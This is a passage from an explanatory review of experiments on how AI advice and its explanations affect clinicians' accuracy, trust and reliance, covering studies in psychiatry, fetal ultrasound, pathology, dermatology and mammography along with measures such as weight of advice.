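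Some recommendations had no explanation. Some had a placebo explanation, which was a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. This gave the clinician almost no information. Feature-based explanations listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. Rule-based explanations gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

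Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best one (1). Without AI, clinicians' choices scored 0.357 on average. Right advice did not significantly improve the average, which ranged from 0.357 to 0.397 across the four versions of the advice. Wrong advice lowered it to 0.299.

| Average score with wrong advice | |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.298 |
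| Placebo | 0.311 |
| Aspects of the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.327 |

The score with the patient's history was significantly below the score without AI. However, Jacobs and colleagues found no significant differences between the kinds of explanation, so the gap between 0.262 and 0.298 may be due to chance and does not establish that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful. The higher score with prescribing rules may also be due to chance, although the rules may have helped by giving clinicians something definite to check.

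Scores were low overall, but a clinician who disagreed with the specialists had not necessarily made a mistake, because several antidepressants are often reasonable for the same patient. Clinicians also mostly ignored the advice. They scored 0.356 with the simulated system, almost exactly what they scored without it, while the system alone would have scored 0.667.

Explanations can also raise doubts without improving decisions. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), 31 medical geneticists tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. They answered once alone and again after seeing an AI's prediction, which was wrong for a third of the photographs. Thirteen of them also saw which parts of the face had influenced the model. Wrong predictions harmed the answers of both groups about equally, but confidence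 fell more among the geneticists who saw the explanation. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong without being able to work out the right answer, though with only 13 people the evidence is weak.

Three of these experiments compared advice with an explanation to the same kind of advice without one, and measured accuracy separately for good and bad advice. The table shows their results on the same scale, in points out of 100.

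| Effect of adding an explanation | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps on chest radiographs (Jabbour and colleagues) | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Aspects of the patient's history (Jacobs and colleagues) | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Prescribing rules (Jacobs and colleagues) | −0.4 | +2.9 |
| Maps of the face (Sümer and colleagues) | −4.4 | +0.8 |

The effects are small and go in both directions, and none is clearly different from zero. Explanations might still help somewhat, because the experiments included too little bad advice to detect a benefit of a few points. But none of the experiments supports the idea that an ordinary explanation lets clinicians catch most of a model's errors.

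### Why most imaging studies look positive

The wider literature seems more encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues examined 34 medical imaging studies that directly measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. They classed 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as a positive result. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The review includes the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive results, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction, and the heat map made no significant difference. Without a group that gets the advice but no explanation, a study can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

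Accuracy also depends on how much of the advice in a study is right, because when most of it is, clinicians become more accurate just by agreeing more often. In some of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues class as mixed, explanations improved accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

Only six of the 51 studies in the review directly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept the AI's errors. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both improvements came from systems designed to make clinicians question the advice. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had chosen because its advice was wrong. In the other, a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed.

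This evidence is also poor. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the review rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. The count of 23 out of 34 therefore gives little evidence about whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

### Which errors can an explanation expose?

An explanation can expose an error if it contains something the clinician can check against what she knows or can find out. Some errors are much easier to detect this way than others.

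Wrong information about the patient, such as the lactate reading from a spoiled blood sample in the previous section, is probably the easiest error for clinicians to catch. The main experiments described here did not include planted errors of this kind, so they can't show how often clinicians would catch them.

An explanation can also show that a model used irrelevant evidence, as Jabbour's heat maps did when they highlighted bone. Clinicians can act on this only if they know that models can learn such shortcuts, and most of Jabbour's participants did not know this. Training might therefore help clinicians catch these errors, though the experiment did not test training.

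Mistakes in interpreting the evidence are harder to detect. When ChestAId misidentified pulmonary oedema as pneumonia, a box around the haze could not reveal the mistake because both conditions cause haze. A doctor who finds an abnormality inside the box may even take it as confirmation of the advice.

When a model misses an abnormality and calls a radiograph normal, an explanation may show which areas the model used, but it can't point to the abnormality. One ChestAId patient had a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Of the 48 physicians who were advised that the radiograph was normal, 10 (21%) gave the right diagnosis, compared with 88% of those who got the right advice.

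Reasons that an explanation leaves out are just as hard to see. One of the wrong recommendations in the antidepressant experiment was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines recommend other drugs. A list of facts that favour venlafaxine can omit the heart disease, and the psychiatrist will notice only if she checks the patient's history herself.

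## How does trust change what clinicians do with the advice?

Developers often add explanations hoping that clinicians will trust the system more, follow its advice more often and so make better decisions. In the first melanoma study in the previous section, however, explanations raised clinicians' trust but barely changed their accuracy. To find out which step fails, researchers have to measure each one separately. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested the whole sequence, from explanations to trust to reliance to accuracy, with clinicians who estimated the age of fetuses.

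### Questionnaires and counts

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Nicolson and colleagues had clinicians rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with statements such as "I trust the algorithm" and "I distrust the algorithm". These ratings apply to the system as a whole, so they don't show which pieces of advice a clinician would follow. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, point out that a person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with her.

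Researchers measure reliance on advice by looking at people's decisions. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch rate is the share of decisions that people change after seeing it. Agreement overstates reliance because people often reach the AI's answer by themselves. In Nicolson's experiment, 35% of the clinicians' estimates fell within the AI's range before they saw it, and 70% did afterwards, so about half of the later agreement would probably have occurred without the advice.

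Neither rate takes account of whether the advice was right, but two newer measures do. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switched to the right answer when the AI gave it. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first kept her answer when the AI was wrong. In the kidney trial with GPT-5, clinicians' relative AI reliance was 48%. About half of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used these measures, but 20 of the 22 recruited lay people, so we can learn little from them about clinicians.

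### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, such as a dose or an age, a clinician can follow the advice part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

Suppose a sonographer estimates a gestational age of 150 days from an ultrasound image of a fetal head. The AI's estimate is 170 days, and she changes hers to 163. She has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65. The table shows other answers she could have given and the error in each if the true age were 168 or 155 days.

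| Final estimate | Weight of advice | What she did | Error if the true age is 168 days | Error if the true age is 155 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 days | −0.3 | Moved away from the advice | 24 days | 11 days |
| 150 days | 0 | Ignored it | 18 days | 5 days |
| 160 days | 0.5 | Went halfway | 8 days | 5 days |
| 163 days | 0.65 | Went most of the way | 5 days | 8 days |
| 170 days | 1 | Adopted it | 2 days | 15 days |
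| 176 days | 1.3 | Overshot it | 8 days | 21 days |

The weight is the same in the last two columns, even though adopting the advice is the best of these answers in one column and among the worst in the other.

The formula also works poorly when the two estimates are equal or close. If the sonographer and the AI both estimate 170 days, the formula divides by zero. If she first estimates 168, sees the AI's estimate of 170 and settles on 173, the weight is 2.5, which makes a small change look like an extreme overreaction. Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases in which the first estimate was within a week of the AI's.

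*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two other repairs. Some researchers change every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1, which hides the people who moved away from the advice or overshot it. Others divide the size of the person's change by that size plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it no longer shows the direction of the change. A sonographer who lowered her estimate from 150 to 130 after the AI suggested 170 would have a weight of −1 on the original formula and 20 ÷ (40 + 20) = 0.33 on the new one, as if she had taken a third of the advice.

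Across many kinds of decision, people move their judgements an average of about 30% of the way towards the advice they receive, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. Moving halfway is sensible when the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person, but too little when the adviser is much more accurate.

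### Ten clinicians and a fetal age

Nicolson's participants were nine British sonographers and one trainee obstetrician. Sonographers normally work out gestational age by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the result with a growth chart. In this study they had to judge it by eye, which they are not trained to do. They assessed the same 65 images three times, at least a day apart, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and its explanation. The AI was a prototype model, which explained its predictions by pairing regions of the image with similar regions from earlier scans of known gestational age.

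| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

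The prediction improved the estimates a great deal. Adding the explanation improved them by a further 1.4 days, but this gain was not significant and could be due to practice, since the explanations always came last. Reliance hardly changed. Trust fell, if it changed at all, but with ten people none of the changes in trust was significant. Only confidence rose significantly both when the prediction was added and when the explanation was added.

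The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy it every time. If the two estimates had independent errors and neither ran systematically high or low, the best fixed weight for the AI would be the clinicians' mean squared error divided by the sum of both mean squared errors. The averages and spreads that Nicolson and colleagues report give mean squared errors of about 944 for the clinicians and 296 for the model, so the best weight is roughly 944 ÷ 1,240, or 0.76. Both estimates came from the same image, so their errors were probably correlated, which would raise the best weight further. The clinicians' weights of 0.65 and 0.71 were therefore somewhat low.

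Nicolson and colleagues classify each estimate by whether the clinician moved closer to the AI's estimate and whether the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than her first one. Her reliance was appropriate if both were true or neither was. She over-relied if she moved towards a worse estimate, and under-relied if she failed to move towards a better one. This method avoids having to decide how many days off a prediction must be before it counts as wrong. By this standard, reliance was appropriate in 66% of cases with predictions and 69% with explanations, again not a significant change. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

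Under this definition, only the direction of a change counts. A sonographer who moves from 150 to 151 days when the AI correctly estimates 170 has relied appropriately, though she has taken almost none of the advice. If the true age is instead 158 days, her first estimate of 150 is 8 days off and the AI's 170 is 12 days off, so moving to 160 counts as over-reliance, even though it cuts her error to 2 days. Nicolson and colleagues say that they are judging whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved. But averaging two mediocre estimates often improves them, so with numerical answers it makes sense to report the change in error too.

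### Ten different responses

The averages hide large differences among the ten clinicians. With explanations, six became more accurate and four became less accurate. One clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% of cases to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. They wrote that seeing which areas the model used had improved "my level of trust and understanding". Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. They said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Two clinicians agreed with the model every time in both stages, and one of them remarked that proof of its accuracy was all the explanation needed.

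Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the explanations did not match how they judge an image. One complained that the highlighted boxes sometimes showed the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the scan was in a different position. These doubts led at least one clinician away from a model that was usually closer to the truth, though such doubts may be reasonable when an explanation exposes a fault.

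Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit. But clinicians who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful tended to be those whose errors had fallen (the correlation between the rating and the change in error was −0.74). With ten people, the data are compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a very strong one, and this was one of many factors the researchers tested.

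### When usefulness does not predict influence

An earlier study of intensive care doctors seems to contradict this. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 doctors each prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) in 16 cases of sepsis. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had given, an AI's suggested dose, or that suggestion with a list of the factors behind it.

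| Average difference from the dose that doctors chose without advice | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggestion changed prescriptions significantly, but adding an explanation did not change them further. Doctors did not spend noticeably longer on cases with an explanation. They rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5. Neither the doctors who gave higher ratings nor those with a more favourable attitude to AI prescribed significantly closer to the AI's dose. The researchers concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

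Nicolson and colleagues compared clinicians' ratings with the change in each clinician's error. The intensive care researchers could not do this, because nobody knows the correct dose for a given patient with sepsis, so they used the difference between the doctor's dose and the AI's. A doctor may find an explanation useful because it persuades her to follow the advice, which moves her dose closer to the AI's, or because it shows her that the advice rests on something irrelevant, which moves her dose further away. If both happen, ratings of usefulness may be unrelated to how close the doses are, even when every doctor has judged the explanation's value correctly.

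With explanations, the error of one of Nicolson's participants fell by 7.1 days, but their agreement with the model rose only from 29% to 37%. Measuring agreement alone would have missed most of this improvement, some of which may have come from estimates that moved towards the AI's range without reaching it.

The contradiction may also be smaller than it looks because Nicolson's result is so uncertain. Until a larger study repeats it, ratings of usefulness are weak evidence of benefit and not evidence of influence. For instance, physicians' ratings of ChestAId's explanations did not indicate that one kind encouraged "reliance without verification".

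### Pathologists with ten seconds

Rosbach and colleagues measured how often AI advice leads experts to abandon a correct answer. They asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Pathologists routinely make such estimates because some genetic tests are reliable only if a sample contains enough tumour DNA. The experts worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model, which also displayed the cells it had detected and some reference examples. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

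With AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong side, matching the AI. They call this share, 7%, the rate of automation bias. In 29 assessments, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct side, also matching the AI. The changes that brought experts into line with the AI therefore did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. A shift from 27% to 24% barely affects the average error but could change whether the patient gets the test.

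The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the line for 5 of the 20 images, experts would have faced wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 changes would be 27% of those. But estimates by eye vary from one day to the next, so some of the 38 might have crossed the line without any advice. A comparison group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how many.

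Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 in each condition. The estimates involved were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the cases were so few and the spread so wide that the difference could be chance. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI when rushed is stronger. Their average on the 0-to-1 measure of reliance described earlier rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a significant difference. This supports the FDA's assumption that people in a hurry rely more on software, though the effect was modest and a countdown on a web page does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long list of waiting cases.

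Rosbach and colleagues regard the influence of the AI's estimate as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In the experts' final estimates, the AI's estimate had a statistical weight of 0.44 and their own first estimate 0.55. Near-equal weights are right for two equally good estimates, so this is not clearly a bias. A greater concern is that the AI's poor estimates also drew the experts towards them, though less strongly than its good ones did. The experts apparently recognised some of the bad advice but could not disregard it completely.

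The clinicians were also more confident with AI, and the more confident they felt about an assisted estimate, the closer it tended to be to the AI's. Confidence may have made them less careful, but it is just as likely that finding that they agreed with the AI made them confident.

### Does the label matter?

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which hospital specialists in internal medicine adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human specialist. They also rated the AI's consultation advice as highly as the human specialist's. If trust in AI as such drove reliance, the adoption rates should have differed.

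An older experiment, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, separated ratings from behaviour more clearly. Its researchers gave radiologists and other physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. They labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or a radiologist, although human experts had written all of it. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate regardless of the label. Radiologists who think poorly of an AI's advice may therefore still follow it.

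Doctors in the intensive care study changed their prescriptions more in response to the AI's doses than to other doctors' doses. This is weak evidence that the AI label itself mattered, because the AI and the other doctors had recommended different doses.

### Visible reasoning and deference

Language models may affect trust in another way, because they present their answers as arguments. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this encourages clinicians to hand over the judgement itself. Their paper is conceptual and does not report an experiment.

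The argument is that when a model displays phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", readers find it natural to think of it as something that reasons. This alone does not make them defer to it, since they don't defer to everyone who can reason. They must also believe that the model knows better than they do. Lack and colleagues think that decades of publicity about machines outperforming doctors have created this second belief, and that the two beliefs together are more persuasive than either alone.

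A clinician can add an adviser's opinion to her own evidence or let it replace that evidence. A doctor who adds it might say that the AI's answer makes pneumonia more likely but that the patient's swollen ankles still count against that diagnosis, while a doctor who lets it replace her evidence stops considering the ankles. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some of them responded that "the model must know something I don't". The explanations should have lowered these clinicians' trust but did not, because they already assumed that the model was the better judge.

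Clinicians may also overgeneralise from one success. A clinician who has seen a model do well on pneumonia may expect it to do equally well on rare diseases, because a person with that skill often would. But the model's skill may depend entirely on what was in its training data.

Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons. The experimental evidence for that is thin. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not follow more of its wrong diagnoses than those who saw a plain diagnosis, which suggests that visible reasoning does not strongly increase deference, although that result rests on only a few cases. Removing the reasons would also remove claims that a clinician could check. The distinction between adding and replacing is still useful, and an experiment could test it by recording whether doctors keep looking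 for contrary evidence after reading the model's reasoning.

### How trust forms, and why errors may not reduce it

People learn how much to trust an ordinary machine from its results. Lack and colleagues give the example of a coffee maker set for seven every morning that works half the time. Its owner soon stops counting on it. A clinician can learn how much to trust an AI in the same way only if she finds out when it was wrong.

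Even with perfect feedback, a doctor's early experience would be a poor guide to an AI's accuracy. If an AI is right 90% of the time, about one doctor in eight would see no errors in her first 20 cases, and about one in eight would see four or more. These doctors might form opposite opinions of the same software. In practice, feedback is far from perfect. A doctor who rejects correct advice and never learns the outcome may remember it as the AI's mistake, and one who accepts wrong advice may never discover the error.

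In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that doctors struggled to learn even with immediate feedback. The 223 participants were recruited online and had identified themselves as doctors. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. For each patient, an AI label rated sensitivity to an experimental drug as high or low. The doctor decided whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because patients with high and low sensitivity labels responded identically.

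In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug had been in each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
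| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 in both groups |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 in both groups |

The treatment rates are averages over all 60 patients, including the first few, when doctors had only the label to go on. They don't show whether doctors followed the labels less as they gained experience. The final ratings are better evidence, because by then the doctors had seen every result, and they still thought the drug worked better in the "highly sensitive" patients.

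Doctors who followed the AI's labels helped create the evidence that seemed to support those labels. At the rates in the table, a typical doctor in the first experiment gave the effective drug to about 27 of the 30 patients with the favourable label and to about 17 of the others. She would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, which made the AI look right. To find the error, she had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. In the second experiment, a typical doctor left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she had few chances to notice that such patients recovered just as often without the drug.

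The doctors' stated trust did not explain their behaviour. In the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues suggest that unspoken attitudes may have mattered more.

The researchers acknowledge a more charitable reading. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and because the disease and drug were unknown, they had no medical knowledge to set against the label. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. This could excuse their decisions, but it is a weaker excuse for their ratings, where they were asked what had happened to the patients they were shown. The experiments also had no group that received labels from a human expert. The same team had found the same pattern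 in lay people, so the problem may be how people learn from any classification rather than trust in AI in particular.

Conspicuous errors do not necessarily stop doctors from consulting AI either. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the suggestions, one of which supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a muscle test that the physicians had never been given. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had destroyed their trust, the misled group might have used it less, though six cases give little time for that to happen.

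These results, and the case of the sonographer who lost interest in an accurate model, suggest that clinicians' trust depends more on what they notice than on how often the system is wrong. They can spot an odd explanation immediately, but may not notice that a label is misleading while they act on it.

### Why more trust is not a goal in itself

Whether clinicians should trust an AI more depends on how good it is and how much they already rely on it. Nicolson's participants gave too little weight to an accurate model, and most would have benefited from relying on it more. The doctors in Vinas's experiments gave too much weight to meaningless labels, so raising their trust would have made things worse. Questionnaire scores might not distinguish these cases. The average rating was slightly higher for the useless AI (3.65 for reliability) than for the good one (3.3 for trust), although the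 questions differed.

Trust that matches a system's overall accuracy is still not enough. If a doctor's software is right 80% of the time and she therefore follows it in a random 80% of cases, she does worse than if she had always followed it, like the colleague in the first section. To do better than the software, she needs a reason to doubt one piece of advice more than another, such as a blurred scan or a finding the software could not have seen.

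## How do medical knowledge and knowledge of AI change the effect of an explanation?

A clinician can doubt a particular piece of advice only if she knows something that counts against it. In the pneumonia case, a chest radiologist has the task expertise to judge whether the coloured haze looks more like infection or fluid. An emergency doctor might not be able to judge that, but she would know from her general medical training that swollen ankles and a history of heart trouble point to heart failure. An engineer with no medical training could do neither, but he would know that a heat map shows where a model responded and not what it responded to, and that models sometimes learn from the text markers on a radiograph.

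Medical knowledge and knowledge of AI help people notice different faults. The clinicians who saw heat maps highlighting bone in Jabbour's experiment knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Most did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they may have had no reason to see the highlighted bone as a warning. An engineer would probably have recognised that fault at once, but could not have told pneumonia from fluid when the map highlighted the right part of the lung.

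### Lay people and written explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how medical knowledge changes people's responses to AI advice about skin disease. The participants were 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

Each participant saw one of four versions of the advice. One gave only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Each of the others added either a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation. One model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V the diagnosis, even when it was wrong, and prompted it for reasons. GPT-4V had no access to the other model's calculations, so its reasons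 could be plausible without reflecting how that model reached the diagnosis.

The lay people decided whether each of 12 skin marks was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. On average, the lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. They mistook fewer harmless moles for melanomas, but their accuracy on melanomas barely changed.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
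|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, they raised performance by 4.8 points when the advice was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the advice was wrong. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, but the gap in performance between right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written explanations. This pattern is consistent with the text making people follow the AI more often without helping them judge its advice.

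At these rates, a written explanation raises lay people's average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so accepting every suggestion would have beaten the participants' average of 75.8%. Following the AI more therefore helped their scores, but it may not be good for their health, because wrongly dismissing a melanoma does far more harm than worrying about a harmless mole, and the AI may be less accurate on photographs that people take at home.

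Lay people also seemed unable to tell good written explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, lay people still gained about 11 points more from written text than from heat maps. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence less reliable as a sign of whether their own answers were right.

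For example, the AI wrongly diagnosed an atypical but harmless mole as a melanoma, with the written explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Before the experiment, participants had learned a standard checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours, so they could check the statement against the photograph and would have found some asymmetry. A dermatologist would give this sign less weight because she would also know that atypical moles are often asymmetrical. The explanation may mislead a reader who does not know this, even though it is true and anyone can check it.

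### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The primary care physicians had a much harder task, because they had to enter up to three possible diagnoses for each image and the right answer could be any of 34 skin conditions. Four conditions, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, made up most of the cases. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right in about 79% of cases.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

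This account is plausible, but the physicians' results are weak evidence for it. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong. They also had few right answers that wrong advice could change. If the cases with wrong advice were of average difficulty, the 153 physicians together would have given only about 44 right answers on them without AI, about 11 of them from the group that saw written explanations. Lay people who saw written explanations lost roughly 30% of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The same rate of loss among the physicians who saw written explanations would have been three or four answers, a difference that could easily have gone undetected.

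Accuracy also cannot show whether physicians who were wrong from the start switched to a wrong diagnosis from the AI. If a physician first thought a rash was ringworm and then adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis of eczema, she was wrong both times and her score did not change, even though she may have followed the AI without question.

Relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that a person keeps when the AI is wrong, helps separate skill from resistance. If wrong advice rarely prompts anyone to find the right answer, then:

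*q* = unaided accuracy on those cases × relative self-reliance

A dermatologist who would be right 80% of the time and keeps three-quarters of her right answers when the AI is wrong has a *q* of 60%. A physician who would be right 11.5% of the time has a *q* of only 11.5%, even if she keeps every right answer. Judged by the share of right answers she keeps, the physician resists wrong advice perfectly, but her patients still get a wrong diagnosis, the AI's or another, in almost nine cases out of ten.

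The physicians' larger problem seems to have been failing to follow correct advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, but they would have reached 79% by copying the AI. If *q* stayed near 12%, their accuracy when the AI was right would have been only about 39%. They seem to have often listed the AI's diagnosis second or third, since one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases. This is reasonable for a doctor who is unsure of a system, and the AI had been much less accurate on the researchers' full set of test images. However, it suggests that the physicians were reluctant to follow advice in general rather than good at spotting errors.

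Physicians gained 25.8 points from the diagnosis alone and 17.7 points when it came with a written explanation. Zewe reports that they did best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4). Written explanations could be much worse for physicians than no explanation, or slightly better. One apparent benefit of written explanations was that physicians who saw them were more confident when they were more accurate (a correlation of 0.49). Without AI, confidence had almost no relation to accuracy (0.08).

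### What the medical students add

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of medical knowledge. The medical students did the same task as the physicians, and Xu and colleagues found that more of the students were "deferential". *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, describes the physicians' resilience as increasing directly with clinical experience.

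The definition of "deferential" makes this hard to interpret. It covers anyone who got no case right when the AI was wrong, and each participant saw only two or three such cases. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get none right, and so count as deferential, about 74% of the time. In a group whose unaided accuracy was three points lower, this would happen about 80% of the time. The reported difference between students and physicians was 6.7 points, which could be explained just by students knowing less dermatology.

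The same difficulty affects another of the study's conclusions, that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people had an unaided accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. But the definition puts people in the second group for answering at least one difficult case correctly, so that group would be more skilled even if everyone responded to the AI the same way. Counting how often students and physicians abandoned a right answer would give a much clearer comparison.

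Deference did not rise or fall steadily with years of medical experience either. Physicians and students with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three, but those with more than 20 years were not clearly different from the least experienced group. The group with more than 20 years was probably small, so its result is very uncertain.

The physicians' apparent resistance was also weaker when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to about four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

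### Experience with the task itself

Experiments on breast imaging give better evidence about task expertise because they compare people within one specialty. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that rates how suspicious an image looks and guides what happens next. The radiologists saw suggested scores that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the 40 wrong.

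| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions (*p*) | Accuracy with wrong suggestions (*q*) | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% |

The last column applies the formula from the first section to suggestions that are right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than someone who accepted every suggestion, and by little more than a percentage point.

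Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestions were right. An evaluation in which the AI made few errors could therefore have concluded that novices using it read mammograms as well as experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong score in over half of the cases.

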